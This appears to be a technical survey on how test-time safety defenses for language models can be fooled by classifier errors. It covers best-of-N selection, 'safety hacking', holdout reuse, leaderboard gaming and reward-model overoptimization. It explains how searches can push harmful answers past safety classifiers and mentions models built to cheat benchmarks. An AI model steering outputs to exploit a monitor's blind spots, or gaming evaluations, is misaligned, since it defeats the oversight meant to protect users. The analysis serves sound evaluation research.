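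Adding a second classifier to the loop helps only if it misses different answers from the first. At p = 0.90, requiring two classifiers with the same error rates to agree would cut the remaining harm from 58.7% to 18.3% if their errors were independent, but would leave it unchanged if their errors were identical. Iyengar's data suggest that errors overlap heavily, at least in math, where a third of the wrong answers to one set of problems fooled at least six of eight language-model judges.

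### When the defense steers toward the errors

These figures all assume that the search does not change the classifier's miss rate. Resampling draws answers without regard to the classifier and then discards some. A defense that follows the classifier's score, or repeatedly edits an answer until the score improves, changes the answers being scored, and some of its edits may make a harmful answer score as safe. The relevant quantity is then the *effective* miss rate, the share of the search's harmful answers that pass the classifier.

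If the effective miss rate rises from 0.15 to 0.50, with p still at 0.30, the remaining harm is 0.15/0.815, or 18.4%, almost three times as much as with independent draws. The true reduction is then 39%, although the reported reduction is still 100%. At an effective miss rate of 0.95, harmful answers pass exactly as often as harmless ones, so the defense does not reduce harm at all.

Steering can also lower p by moving the model from complying to refusing, and the TSA results showed some signs of this. The two effects work against each other. With an effective miss rate of 0.50, the search has to reduce the harmful share of its candidates from 30% to about 11% just to match plain resampling. The in-loop score is zero whether or not a defense achieves this, so finding out requires checking its actual answers.

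### The winner's curse

Best-of-N selects on the score itself, not only on a pass or fail, so it is subject to the winner's curse. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gives a simple example, which the Effective Altruism Forum quotes in its entry *Optimizer's curse*. A decision maker evaluates three options that are all worth exactly zero. Each estimate is unbiased, with a normally distributed error of standard deviation 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the decision maker overestimates the chosen option by 0.85 on average.

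Candidate answers usually differ in quality, so let the score be S = R + E, where R is an answer's true safety, E is the classifier's error, and higher means safer. Let R and E be independent and normal, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. On average, half of any high score then comes from the answer and half from the error, so an answer that scores s has an expected true safety of s/2. For the winner of a best-of-N selection, the averages are:

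| Answers drawn | Winner's score | Winner's true safety |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.20 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 |

The in-loop score would show twice the real gain at every N. An independent judge whose errors were unrelated to the classifier's would, on average, give the values in the right-hand column. More generally, the real fraction of the gain is the variance of R divided by the variance of S. If the classifier's errors were half as large, this fraction would be 0.8, and the score would overstate the gain by a quarter.

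In this example selection always helps, and the only damage is to the reported number. That depends on the errors being normal.

### Light and heavy error tails

A very high score can mean that the answer is very safe or that the classifier made a very large error. Which is more likely depends on the upper tail of the error distribution, meaning how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

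In this example, each answer is either safe (R = 1) or harmful (R = 0), and 30% are harmful. The table gives the chance that an answer with a given score is harmful, for three kinds of error on the same scale. Normal errors have a light tail. Laplace errors become rarer by the same factor with each equal increase in size. Cauchy errors have a heavy tail, so very large ones remain fairly common.

| Score | Normal errors | Laplace errors | Cauchy errors |
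|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.7% | 13.6% | 14.6% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 13.6% | 21.9% |
| 10 | 0.003% | 13.6% | 25.8% |

A harmful answer needs an error one unit larger than a safe answer does to reach the same score. With normal errors, the larger error becomes less and less likely relative to the smaller one as scores rise, so a high score is strong evidence of safety. With Laplace errors, the relative likelihood stays the same, so a score of 10 is no more reassuring than a score of 2. With Cauchy errors, the two errors become almost equally likely at high scores, and the chance of harm rises back toward the original 30%.

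Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove that best-of-N follows the same pattern when true quality has an upper limit and the errors don't depend on it. As N grows, the selected answer's quality approaches the best possible under normal errors, levels off under Laplace errors, and returns to that of an unselected answer under heavy-tailed errors. This return can require a very large N. In simulations with one mildly heavy-tailed error distribution, quality was still rising at N = 512.

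A resampling defense is closer to keeping outputs whose score exceeds a threshold than to picking the output with the maximum score. Earlier theorems in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describe how the expected true quality of the kept outputs changes as that threshold rises without limit. If the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the tail of true quality, expected quality falls back to that of an unselected output, so a stricter threshold is not always safer. If the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, expected quality grows without limit.

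Kwa and colleagues add that independence "seems to be violated in practice". This matters because, as Gui and colleagues show, even normally distributed errors can make best-of-N do worse than a random choice if they vary most on the worst answers. A safety classifier could well have this fault, since its errors may vary most on the strange or disguised text in which harmful answers come.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, estimate when this takes effect. Let safe answers have an average score of 3 with a standard deviation of 1, and harmful answers an average of 0 with a standard deviation of 2. A safe answer beats a harmful one 91% of the time, so best-of-2 clearly helps. But the top score among harmful answers grows faster as N rises, and their formula for the point where it catches up is

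N ≈ exp((difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²))

Here that is exp(4.5), or about 90 draws. Yano and colleagues present it as a rough scale for the best N, not its exact value. In the limit of many draws, the selected answer is always harmful. A test of the classifier on pairs of answers would show 91% accuracy and would not reveal this problem.

Moderation scores lie between 0 and 1, so they can't literally have heavy tails. The same issue arises in another form, because best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores. Gui and colleagues express the expected quality of the selected answer as

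V(N) = ∫ Q(u) × N × u^(N−1) du, for u from 0 to 1

where Q(u) is the average true quality of answers whose score ranks at quantile u. The factor N × u^(N−1) shifts the weight toward the top as N grows. At N = 64, about half of all selected answers come from the top 1% of scores. Quality can decline with N only if Q turns down somewhere, and at large N the part that matters is the very top, which the classifier's average accuracy barely reflects.

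*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* states a theorem that as N grows, any bounded true reward either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once. A developer could then find the best N by stopping at the peak. The theorem seems too strong. Gui and colleagues prove only that V has no more turning points than Q, and a Q that falls and recovers at widely separated ranks can make V do the same. Stopping at the first decline is safe if Q has a single peak, but checking that requires labeled answers.

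Developers also cannot extrapolate from small budgets. Dorner and colleagues prove that, for any accuracy results from resampling or best-of-N up to a given budget, some classifier would produce nearly the same results and then fail completely at higher budgets, while another would go on to reach perfect accuracy. As the budget grows, results depend less on how the classifier treats ordinary answers and more on the few answers it scores as safest.

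### Safety hacking when a reward model ranks the survivors

Wachi and colleagues use the term *safety hacking* for cases where their filter-and-rank pipeline returns an unsafe answer that the safety classifier accepted.

If the system picked at random among the accepted answers, the chance of safety hacking would be κ, the harmful share of accepted answers. The resampling formula gives κ, which is 6.3% in the example with p = 0.30 and doesn't depend on N. The reward model can move the chance above or below κ, depending on which answers get its highest rewards.

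To make this precise, pick any reward level t. Let A(t) be the probability that a single draw is safe, accepted and has a reward above t, and let B(t) be the same probability for an unsafe answer. If no safe accepted answer exceeds t and at least one unsafe accepted answer does, the system must return an unsafe one. Wachi and colleagues therefore have a lower bound on the chance of safety hacking:

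(1 − A(t))^N − (1 − A(t) − B(t))^N

Swapping the roles of the two groups gives an upper bound:

1 − (1 − B(t))^N + (1 − A(t) − B(t))^N

Both bounds hold for every t, so one can choose the t that gives the tightest bound. With 100 draws, A(t) = 0.001 and B(t) = 0.01, the system returns an unsafe answer at least 57% of the time. With 100 draws, A(t) = 0.05 and B(t) = 0.0005, it returns one at most 5.4% of the time. If no safe answer can score above t and B(t) = 0.01, the lower bound is 63% at N = 100 and 99% at N = 500.

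Their limit theorem follows from the lower bound. Suppose t can rise with N so that the expected number of safe accepted answers above it, N × A(t), goes to zero while the expected number of unsafe ones, N × B(t), goes to infinity. Then the chance of safety hacking approaches 1. This happens, for instance, when the true rewards of accepted answers lie within a limited range and the reward model's errors have a wider normal tail on unsafe answers than on safe ones. The result holds however rare the unsafe answers are, provided they exist.

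The proof that average accuracy offers no protection uses a model with just two possible outputs. It gives a safe answer with probability 1 − e and an unsafe one with probability e. The classifier accepts both, and the reward model scores the unsafe answer slightly higher. The system then returns the unsafe answer whenever it appears among the N draws, which has probability

1 − (1 − e)^N

For e = 0.001, the probability of getting the unsafe answer is 0.1% with one draw, 9.5% with 100, 63% with 1,000 and 99% with about 4,600. The root-mean-square errors of the classifier and the reward model are both proportional to √e, so they shrink toward zero as e does. But however small e is, a few times 1/e draws are enough to make the unsafe answer nearly certain.

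This example is also the worst case for its e and N, because a system can return an unsafe answer only if it has drawn one. With 16 draws and e = 0.001, the chance of returning an unsafe answer is at most 1.6%. The theorem is therefore more worrying for systems that draw thousands of candidates, or for prompts on which the classifier accepts a few percent of unsafe answers, than for a chatbot that compares a handful of candidates on ordinary requests.

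A simulation by Wachi and colleagues isolates the effect of the tails. The classifier accepted safe answers making up 39% of the candidates and unsafe answers making up 1%, and rejected the rest. The unsafe answers had much lower true rewards, but the reward model's errors on them were five times as large as on the safe ones. As the number of draws, N, rose from 1 to 8,192, the unsafe share of returned answers rose from 2.3% to 99.96%. When the researchers made the errors equally large for both groups, the unsafe share fell to zero by N = 32. In their tests with real language models, the choice of reward model also determined whether more draws made the output more or less harmful.

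### A bound for selection that stays close to the accepted answers

One way to limit the damage is to select less aggressively. Wachi and colleagues measure how far a selection rule departs from a random choice among accepted answers with a coverage coefficient C. For each possible answer, it takes the squared probability that the rule returns it, divides by the answer's probability under random choice, and adds up the results. A random choice has C = 1. A rule that picks evenly from the top half of accepted answers has C = 2. They prove that the chance h of returning an unsafe answer satisfies

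|h − κ| ≤ √((C − 1) × κ × (1 − κ))

With κ = 6.3%, a rule with C = 1.25 returns an unsafe answer at most 18.5% of the time, and a rule with C = 2 at most 30.7%. The bound is often loose. For example, picking evenly from the top half can at most double the unsafe share, to 12.7%, which happens if all the unsafe answers are in that half.

For best-of-N, the bound quickly becomes useless as the number of accepted candidates, M, grows. With no ties, C is M²/(2M − 1), or roughly M/2. The limit is 57% for ten accepted candidates and above 100% for a hundred.

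Wachi and colleagues therefore propose constrained pessimistic sampling, which caps extreme rewards and then picks at random among the accepted answers, giving more weight to those with higher rewards. The setting β controls how strongly the method favors higher rewards. C can't exceed 1 plus the range of the capped rewards divided by β, so the bound doesn't worsen as N, the number of answers drawn, increases.

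The method can't remove unsafe answers that the classifier has already accepted. The paper also bounds κ, the share of accepted answers that are unsafe, by ε²/(b²q), where ε is the classifier's root-mean-square error, b is the safety score needed to pass, and q is the share of draws that pass. An error of 0.2, a threshold of 0.95 and a pass rate of 0.7 give a limit of 6.3%. The cautious rule protects against a bad reward model, but if the reward model happens to prefer safe answers, ordinary best-of-N can push harm below κ while the cautious rule stays closer to it.

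### Searches that learn from the classifier as they go

The theorems on best-of-N and safety hacking assume independent draws from a fixed distribution. Wachi and colleagues point out that this assumption excludes tree search, self-refinement and other methods in which earlier scores influence later candidates. They suspect that such methods amplify a classifier's errors more strongly, but their results don't establish it. The theory therefore doesn't cover TSA, TIDE, value-filtered decoding or GGRO.

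Some theory exists for stepwise methods. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) studies generation in which a verifier estimates at every step how promising the unfinished text is, and shows that small errors can add up. In one example, a model writes a string of the letters a, b and c, and the goal is a string without c. The verifier is correct except that it slightly overrates any text that has just gained an a. If it overrates by 10%, the letter a makes up 52.4% of the string instead of 50%. That excess is too small to notice in 100 letters. In 10,000 letters it is almost five standard deviations, and the output is clearly different from what a correct verifier would produce. The strings still avoid c, so the error shifts the mix of letters without breaking the rule. But a safety classifier that slightly underestimates the harm in some way of writing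 would push an answer toward it at every step.

In another example from Rohatgi and colleagues, the verifier's estimate is correct but always one step late. It therefore can't distinguish between the options for the next step, and the guided model writes exactly as it would without guidance. Their remedy is to let the search step back at random and reconsider. They prove that, for a broad class of errors, this prevents the damage from growing as the output gets longer.

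They guarantee that the finished answers follow the distribution that the final scoring rule defines. If that rule is "the safety classifier accepts", a flawless search returns the same mix of answers as resampling, so the harmful share is again pm / (pm + (1 − p)(1 − f)).

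## What the theory of holdout reuse covers

The selection formulas describe a classifier that makes the same errors however much data the evaluation uses. An evaluation can also go wrong when every example is scored correctly, because the researchers have reused the same examples too often. Statisticians have worked out how much a holdout set can be reused and how to extend that limit. Their results cover only part of the problem with evaluating a defense that queries its classifier thousands of times.

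### How reuse turns noise into accuracy

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, demonstrated the danger with data that contain nothing to learn. They gave each of 20,000 examples a random label, plus or minus one, and 10,000 random numbers as features, so no classifier can be right about more than 50% of new examples. They used half the examples as a training set and half as a holdout set.

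Many researchers would consider their simulated analyst careful. It looks for features that correlate with the label in the training set, and keeps a feature only if its correlation in the holdout set has the same sign and both correlations are at least one standard deviation from zero. The 500 kept features with the strongest training correlations then vote on the label. This classifier scored over 63% on both the training and holdout sets, but 50% on fresh data.

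The 63% follows from how the analyst selected the features. About 5% of the 10,000 pure-noise features, or roughly 500, pass both checks by luck. Each one alone predicts the label correctly for about 50.6% of the holdout examples. These small advantages add up because all 500 features favor the correct label on the holdout set, which is why the analyst chose them. Their combined vote averages about a third of a standard deviation on the correct side, and a normal variable with that average is on the correct side 63% of the time.

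An analyst can inflate a score without looking at any features. Blum and Hardt (2015) describe such an attack in *The Ladder*. It targets the public leaderboard of a machine-learning competition, where participants submit predicted labels and see how many are right. The attacker submits k sets of random labels, keeps those that score at least 50%, and takes a majority vote among them. On a test set of n examples, the vote beats chance by an amount that grows like √(k/n), but it does no better than chance on examples the leaderboard doesn't score.

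### The price of many questions

Suppose a team wants to measure k harm rates, one for each version of its defense, and wants all of them to be within ε of their values over the whole population of prompts with probability 1 − δ. If the team fixes all k versions before it sees any results, it can use one test set for all of them. Hubis, Wu and Zhang (2019), in *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development*, give the standard requirement for its size:

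n ≥ ln(2k/δ) / (2ε²)

For k = 1,000, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 2,100 examples. That is less than three times the roughly 740 required for a single question. Many safety benchmarks are too small even for one question. With 300 prompts, the margin is 7.8 percentage points for one version and 13.3 points for 1,000 versions.

The formula fails if the team designs version 2 after seeing the score of version 1. Version 2 then depends on the test set, as the 500 noise features did. The simplest remedy is to collect a fresh test set for every version, which multiplies the requirement by k:

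n ≥ k × ln(2k/δ) / (2ε²)

In the example, that is about 2.1 million examples.

### Thresholdout

Dwork and colleagues designed Thresholdout to avoid most of this cost. The analyst can study the training set freely but can reach the holdout set only through the algorithm. A question is any function that gives each example a number between 0 and 1, such as 1 when a classifier gets the example wrong, and the analyst wants to know its average over the population. For each question, Thresholdout does the following:

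1. It computes the average on the training set and the average on the holdout set.
2. It checks whether the two differ by more than a threshold, such as 0.01, to which it has added a little random noise.
3. If they do not, it returns the training average. The analyst learns only that the holdout set roughly agrees.
4. If they do, it returns the holdout average with fresh noise added, redraws the noise in the threshold and subtracts one from a budget B.
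5. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

The noise makes the answers *differentially private*, which means replacing any one holdout example would barely change the probability of any answer. An analyst who learns so little about individual examples can't build a classifier that exploits their quirks.

The guarantee covers m questions in total. With probability 1 − β, every answer is within τ of the population average, until the analyst has asked B questions on which the training average was off by more than τ/2. The holdout set has to be at least a constant times this large:

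(ln(m/β) / τ²) × min(B, √(B × ln(ln(m/β)/τ)))

The amount of holdout data Thresholdout needs grows only logarithmically with the total number of questions, but roughly with the square root of the number that overfit the training set. If all k questions overfit, Thresholdout needs about √k times as much data as a single question would, compared with k times as much for a fresh holdout set per question. For k = 1,000, √k is about 32.

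That comparison leaves out the constants, which are large. With the values Dwork and colleagues state in their theorem, 1,000 overfitting questions at a margin of 0.05 would need about 7 billion holdout examples, over 3,000 times more than the fresh sets Thresholdout is meant to replace. They say these values aren't intended for direct use, and they chose much smaller ones for their own simulation. There, they ran Thresholdout on the noise data with a holdout set of 10,000, and it prevented the overfitting and reported an accuracy close to 50%. When they made 20 of the features weakly informative, the analyst still found a good classifier.

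No efficient method can do much better than the square root in the worst case. Dwork and colleagues credit Hardt and Ullman, and later Steinke and Ullman, with proving that, under a cryptographic assumption, an adversary who knows the true distribution can defeat any efficient algorithm with slightly more than n² adaptive questions.

### The Ladder and the Generic Holdout

One way around this limit is to answer fewer kinds of questions. A leaderboard needs an accurate score only for the best entry so far, so Blum and Hardt's Ladder mechanism compares each new entry with the previous best. If the new score is better by a set margin, the Ladder rounds and publishes it. Otherwise, it repeats the old best score, and the participant learns only that the entry was not a clear improvement.

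The proof relies on a limit to how many improvements a participant can make. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so a margin of 0.02 allows at most about 50 improvements, however many entries the participant submits. Each new entry depends on the test set only through the record of those improvements. The proof therefore lists every possible record, treats the entries that would follow from each as fixed in advance, and applies the ordinary formula to all of them. There are very many such entries, but the error depends on their number only through its logarithm, and it shrinks like (log(kn)/n)^(1/3).

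Blum and Hardt ran the majority-vote attack against a simulated leaderboard with 4,000 labels. The usual scoring method on Kaggle, a competition platform, produced a strongly inflated score, while the Ladder's score stayed within ordinary chance variation. The Ladder's protection weakens if one participant opens several accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of examples needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

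In *The Generic Holdout*, Nakkiran and Błasiok (2018) restrict the answer further. An analyst proposes a hypothesis and learns only whether it passes on the holdout set, without a score or a p-value. As long as every answer is "false", the analyst's record of answers is the same whatever the holdout data are, so the next hypothesis does not depend on those data. The number of false hypotheses a holdout set can reject therefore grows exponentially with its size, provided the analyst stops after confirming a few true ones.

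Suppose a team proposes up to 1,000 versions of a defense, one after another, learns each time only whether the evaluator flags less than 5% of the answers, and stops at the first success. With about 2,000 prompts, there is at most a 5% chance that the team stops at a version whose flagged rate over the population is 10% or more. The table compares this with the other arrangements, all for 1,000 questions, a margin of five points and 95% confidence.

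| Arrangement | What the team learns | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| Questions fixed in advance | Every score | 2,100 |
| Fresh set for each adaptive question | Every score | 2.1 million |
| Thresholdout, with its published constants | Every score | 7 billion |
| The Ladder, with the best choice of margin | Best score so far | 350,000 |
| Generic Holdout | Pass or fail, until the first pass | 2,000 |

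*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies the counting argument to AI systems that repeatedly modify themselves and keep the changes that raise a benchmark score. Its method, REUSE, returns only the decision to accept or reject a change, and requires stronger evidence as the number of possible records grows. With eight proposals per round and five earlier acceptances, there are about 81 trillion possible records by round 200. The test remains usable because the natural logarithm of that number is only 32. In the paper's experiments, a language model proposed changes to a machine-learning program for 200 rounds. Under the existing acceptance rules compared, up to 20.7% of the accepted changes were not real improvements. REUSE accepted no such changes, and the final programs performed about as well.

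### How much reuse has distorted benchmarks

The theory describes the worst case. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) examined how years of reuse had affected real benchmarks. They built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labeled photographs, using images from the original sources and following the original labeling procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy was 3 to 15 percentage points lower on the new CIFAR-10 test set and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet test set.

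The pattern of losses across models doesn't fit overfitting, although the drop itself looks like it. Later models had more opportunity to adapt to the old test sets, so overfitting should have made them lose the most. On CIFAR-10, the best recent model lost 2.9 points while one of the oldest methods lost 12.5, and the ranking hardly changed on either benchmark. Recht and colleagues conclude that the new images were slightly harder, but acknowledge that their data can't rule out a form of overfitting that lowers every model's accuracy by about the same amount.

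One of their follow-up experiments is more relevant to safety evaluation than the main result. They made three new ImageNet test sets from the same pool of correctly labeled photographs, varying only how many human workers had to agree that an image showed its label. Compared with the original test set, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on the set that required the least agreement and 2.1 points higher on the set that required the most. How strictly people applied the labeling standard therefore changed the results by about 14 points.

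Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, could separate reuse from such differences because Kaggle splits each competition's test set in two. Participants see their scores on the public part throughout the competition, and scores on the private part decide the winner. In most of the 120 competitions studied, the two scores agreed closely, even after as many as 35,000 submissions. Among the top 10% of entries, the public score sometimes exceeded the private one, but typically by less than one percentage point of accuracy. The large gaps came from competitions with faulty splits or tiny test sets, such as one with 90 public examples. Roelofs and colleagues suggest test sets of at least 10,000 examples to protect against adaptive overfitting.

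This mild record has several compatible explanations. Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers who respond only to clear improvements are in effect running the Ladder by hand. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) found that competing models make much the same mistakes. On average, any two of 66 ImageNet models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were independent. Testing a thousand similar models therefore gives far fewer than a thousand independent chances of a lucky score. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) adds that overfitting is harder when there are many possible labels, as in ImageNet, which has hundreds of categories.

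These protections carry over only partly to safety benchmarks. Versions of one defense are likely to be similar, which helps, but verdicts are usually binary and the test sets are small. Mania and colleagues calculate that ImageNet's 50,000 validation images could be used to test about 257,000 models fixed in advance, with every score accurate to within one percentage point. A benchmark of 300 prompts is too small to measure even one defense that precisely.

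### Language-model leaderboards

The record for language models is less reassuring, partly because the incentives are stronger. Chatbot Arena ranks models by asking people to choose between two anonymous answers. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the Arena let some companies test many variants privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4. Although the Arena uses new prompts every day, the published score still suffers from the winner's curse, because the company chose the variant for its high score on a limited number of votes. New votes on the same variant would correct the score.

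Singh and colleagues also found a different kind of problem. They trained models on increasing amounts of Arena data and tested them on ArenaHard, a set of similar prompts. Increasing the share of Arena data in the training data from zero to 70% raised the win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%. A model trained this way has learned what scores well on this kind of test, so it would also score well on new prompts from the same source.

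Leaderboards also increasingly report several scores. Allouah and Duchi (2026) show in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* that this can undo the Ladder's protection. Few entries can be the new best on a single score, but when users can weight many scores as they like, far more entries can be the best under some weighting, and each one reveals something about the test set. They prove that the worst-case scaling returns to √k once the number of criteria reaches a multiple of log k.

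Allouah and Duchi also attacked saved copies of four language-model benchmarks. Their entries were random rules for sending each prompt to one of two models, and the final entry combined these rules by majority vote. When the leaderboard showed only new records in the overall score, the attacker undeservedly finished first on the test set in 49% of trials on average. When it showed the task scores of every entry that no earlier entry had beaten on every task, the average was 95%. On one benchmark, HELM Lite, the rate rose from 0.8% to 99.2%. A safety benchmark that reports a dozen harm categories and a refusal rate gives this more detailed kind of feedback. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development causes undeserved wins.

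Reuse differs from contamination, in which a model has learned the test answers. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) reports that small models built to cheat scored above the leading models on most tasks in HELM Lite. On a legal test, one scored 99.9%, while the best score without cheating was 75.7%.

### Why fresh prompts do not expose the validity gap

All of these guarantees concern a fixed score. Dwork and colleagues start with a function that gives each example a number, and Sun and colleagues start with a rule s(A, W) that scores system A on task W. Their theorems relate the average score on the test set to the average over the population. The proofs hold whether or not the score measures the right thing.

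In a safety evaluation, the examples are prompts. A defense D turns a prompt x into an answer D(x), and an evaluator J returns 1 if it flags the answer and 0 if it doesn't. The error in a reported harm rate then has two parts:

reported rate − true harm rate = (reported rate − average of J(D(x)) over all prompts) + (average of J(D(x)) over all prompts − true harm rate)

The first bracket is the sampling gap and the second is the validity gap. Holdout theory bounds the first bracket only.

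The classifier in the resampling defense discussed earlier measured a harmful rate of zero, although 6.3% of the answers that reached users were harmful. If the defense were tested on 740 prompts that nobody has used before, the result would again be zero. The standard formula would place the population value within five percentage points of zero with 95% confidence, a range that already excludes 6.3%. Testing on a million new prompts would narrow the margin to 0.14 points around the same incorrect estimate of zero.

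The special mechanisms don't help either. Thresholdout would compare flagged rates of zero on the training and holdout prompts, return zero and use none of its budget. The Ladder would report a zero that no later entry could beat. The Generic Holdout would confirm the hypothesis that the harm rate is below 1%. All three answers are correct for the score the team supplied.

In the noise simulation, fresh data exposed the false 63% because that score came from chance patterns in 10,000 particular examples. A classifier, however, can make the same kinds of miss on new prompts, and the defense can find them because it queries the classifier again on each one. Evaluators have to judge the answers another way to detect these misses.

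A defense such as TSA can query the moderation service many times without overusing its test set. TSA may send the service up to 90 answers for each of 2,000 prompts, or 180,000 in all, but each search concerns one prompt, and its outcome does not affect how TSA treats the next. If the researchers fixed the settings beforehand, the whole evaluation counts as a single question in holdout theory. TSA's zeros could therefore be an excellent estimate of how often the service would flag its answers to similar prompts.

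### When a team tunes on the test prompts

The theory does apply once results on the test prompts influence the defense. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) describes tuning hyperparameters this way as common practice in machine learning. For a test-time defense, these hyperparameters could include the stopping threshold, the number of retries or a phrase that steers the model toward safer answers.

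Suppose a team tries 200 steering phrases on 300 prompts, and the classifier would flag 10% of the answers across all possible prompts with any of the phrases. If chance affected each phrase's result independently, the best phrase would have a flagged rate between 5% and 6% on the 300 prompts. On fresh prompts, its rate would return to about 10%. The team could detect this with a holdout set, and if it wanted to keep adjusting its phrases, it could use the Ladder or the Generic Holdout.

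In practice, the loss is often smaller, because similar settings tend to fail on the same prompts. The GGRO researchers compared seven thresholds on 100 prompts, for which the formula for fixed questions allows errors of up to 17 points. But the harm rate barely changed between neighboring settings, so their choice is very unlikely to have been due to luck. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found no overfitting to the selection data in about 60% of the searches it examined.

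Tuning can widen the validity gap at the same time. One of the 200 phrases might make the model write in an indirect style that the classifier often misclassifies as harmless. That phrase would have the lowest score on the test prompts, and its score would stay low on fresh prompts because the classifier would make the same mistake there. A holdout set removes the advantage that came from luck with the test prompts, but not the advantage that came from the classifier's errors.

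### Can the classifier's labels count as a holdout set?

The theory might extend to the validity gap if we treat the human labels used to train the safety classifier as the holdout set. These labels are finite, and some of the classifier's errors arise because people happened to label certain answers and not others. A defense that searches for low scores therefore consults the same labels indirectly with each query, perhaps making them slightly less reliable as a holdout set each time.

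The analogy would be exact if a company recruited n raters at random and its classifier returned, for any answer, the share of them who would call it harmful. The raters would take the place of the examples, and each answer the defense tried would be a question about them. The quantity to estimate would be the share of all people who would call the answer harmful. A defense could find answers that this panel happened to judge too leniently, and a new panel would expose them. All the earlier bounds would hold, so a panel of 740 would estimate the share to within five points for one answer, and 90 answers fixed in advance would require about 1,640 raters. An adaptive search would require more, unless the company added noise or gave only coarse replies.

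The proofs for this panel do not apply to real classifiers. The panel's score is an average over raters, so no single rater can change it by more than 1/n, and Thresholdout's guarantee depends on that limit. A trained classifier predicts the verdict on a new answer from verdicts on other answers. Its score for an unusual answer may depend heavily on a few labeled examples that resemble it, or on none. A search for low scores can end up selecting such answers.

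The theorems also require the labeled data to come from the same population as the cases of interest. People usually label ordinary answers, but a defense alters or selects answers, and the distribution of those answers depends on the classifier. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that judges became much less reliable when the attack, the model or the type of harm changed. It also found that best-of-N attacks, which keep trying until the judge reports a success, benefited disproportionately from the judge's false alarms. A defense that keeps trying until the judge reports safety would probably benefit from harmful answers that the judge misses.

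Finally, the extension can only cover errors that more labels would remove. If the labeling instructions treat every slur as harmful, or if the classifier can't follow a long answer to its end, even a million more labels from the same process would leave the error in place. In terms of the panel, all raters share this bias, so a new panel would repeat it.

A team could measure how much of the gap the extension covers by training a second classifier in the same way on a fresh sample of labels, then using it to score the answers that the first one approved. If it flagged more of them than its usual false-alarm rate would predict, the excess would be the part of the gap that came from the first classifier's particular labels. The jailbreak study that Chouldechova and colleagues reran comes close to this test, although it searched for harmful answers. Replacing the judge with its sibling scorer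 during selection made only a modest difference, so little of the apparent success depended on which examples each model was trained on. The rest was either real or due to errors that the two models shared, and adding a third classifier trained in the same way would not have shown which.

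## Experiments that track the target score and a separate score

Distinguishing real gains from shared errors requires an outside scorer of a different kind from the in-loop model, the model whose score the search optimizes. The most informative experiments record both scores at every stage of the search. If the in-loop score keeps improving while the outside score falls, the search has probably begun to exploit the in-loop model's errors. Researchers first used this design to study general answer quality and later applied it to safety filters.

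### The gold-model design

Plotting such curves takes far more human ratings than most teams can buy. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the cost by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They treated this "gold" model's scores as the truth, used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on most of those labels. A proxy then picked the best of N answers, and the gold model scored the winner. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that the gold model is generally much larger than the proxy because human preferences are too complex for a reward model to capture fully.

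As N grew, the proxy's score for the winner kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. Gao and colleagues found that this formula fits the gold score:

gold gain = d × (α − β × d), where d = √(ln N − (N − 1)/N)

The distance d measures how far selection has moved the answers from what the model ordinarily writes. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. The constant α sets how much selection helps at first, and β sets how quickly that benefit shrinks as d grows. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the formula from results with up to 1,000 draws and then tested its predictions with up to 60,000.

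The decline is slow because d grows slowly with N. If the gold score peaks at 100 draws, then by the formula 92% of the peak gain remains at 1,000 draws and 56% at 60,000, and the gain reaches zero only at about 5 million. The proxy's score grows roughly in proportion to d when N is large, so it would be about two-thirds higher at 60,000 draws than at 100. A developer who compared 100 draws with 1,000 would see a clear improvement in the proxy's score and might not notice the small loss in gold score.

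In the simplest form of the winner's curse, where errors are independent and normally distributed, selection inflates the score but true quality still rises. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the fall in true quality to a different problem. Selection favors answers unlike those in the proxy's training data, and the proxy's score is a less reliable measure of their quality. For example, a proxy might learn to reward longer answers and continue to do so after extra length has stopped helping.

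### How far more training data helps

More labels make a proxy harder to exploit, but with diminishing returns. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, and selecting outputs with them did little to raise the gold score. Above that number, every proxy improved with more data. The improvement came from new comparisons, since training four times on the same ones didn't change the gold score.

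Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and measured the effect of data more precisely. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and let each one choose among up to 8,192 answers to 128 new prompts. The highest gold score that best-of-N reached at any N grew in line with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy.

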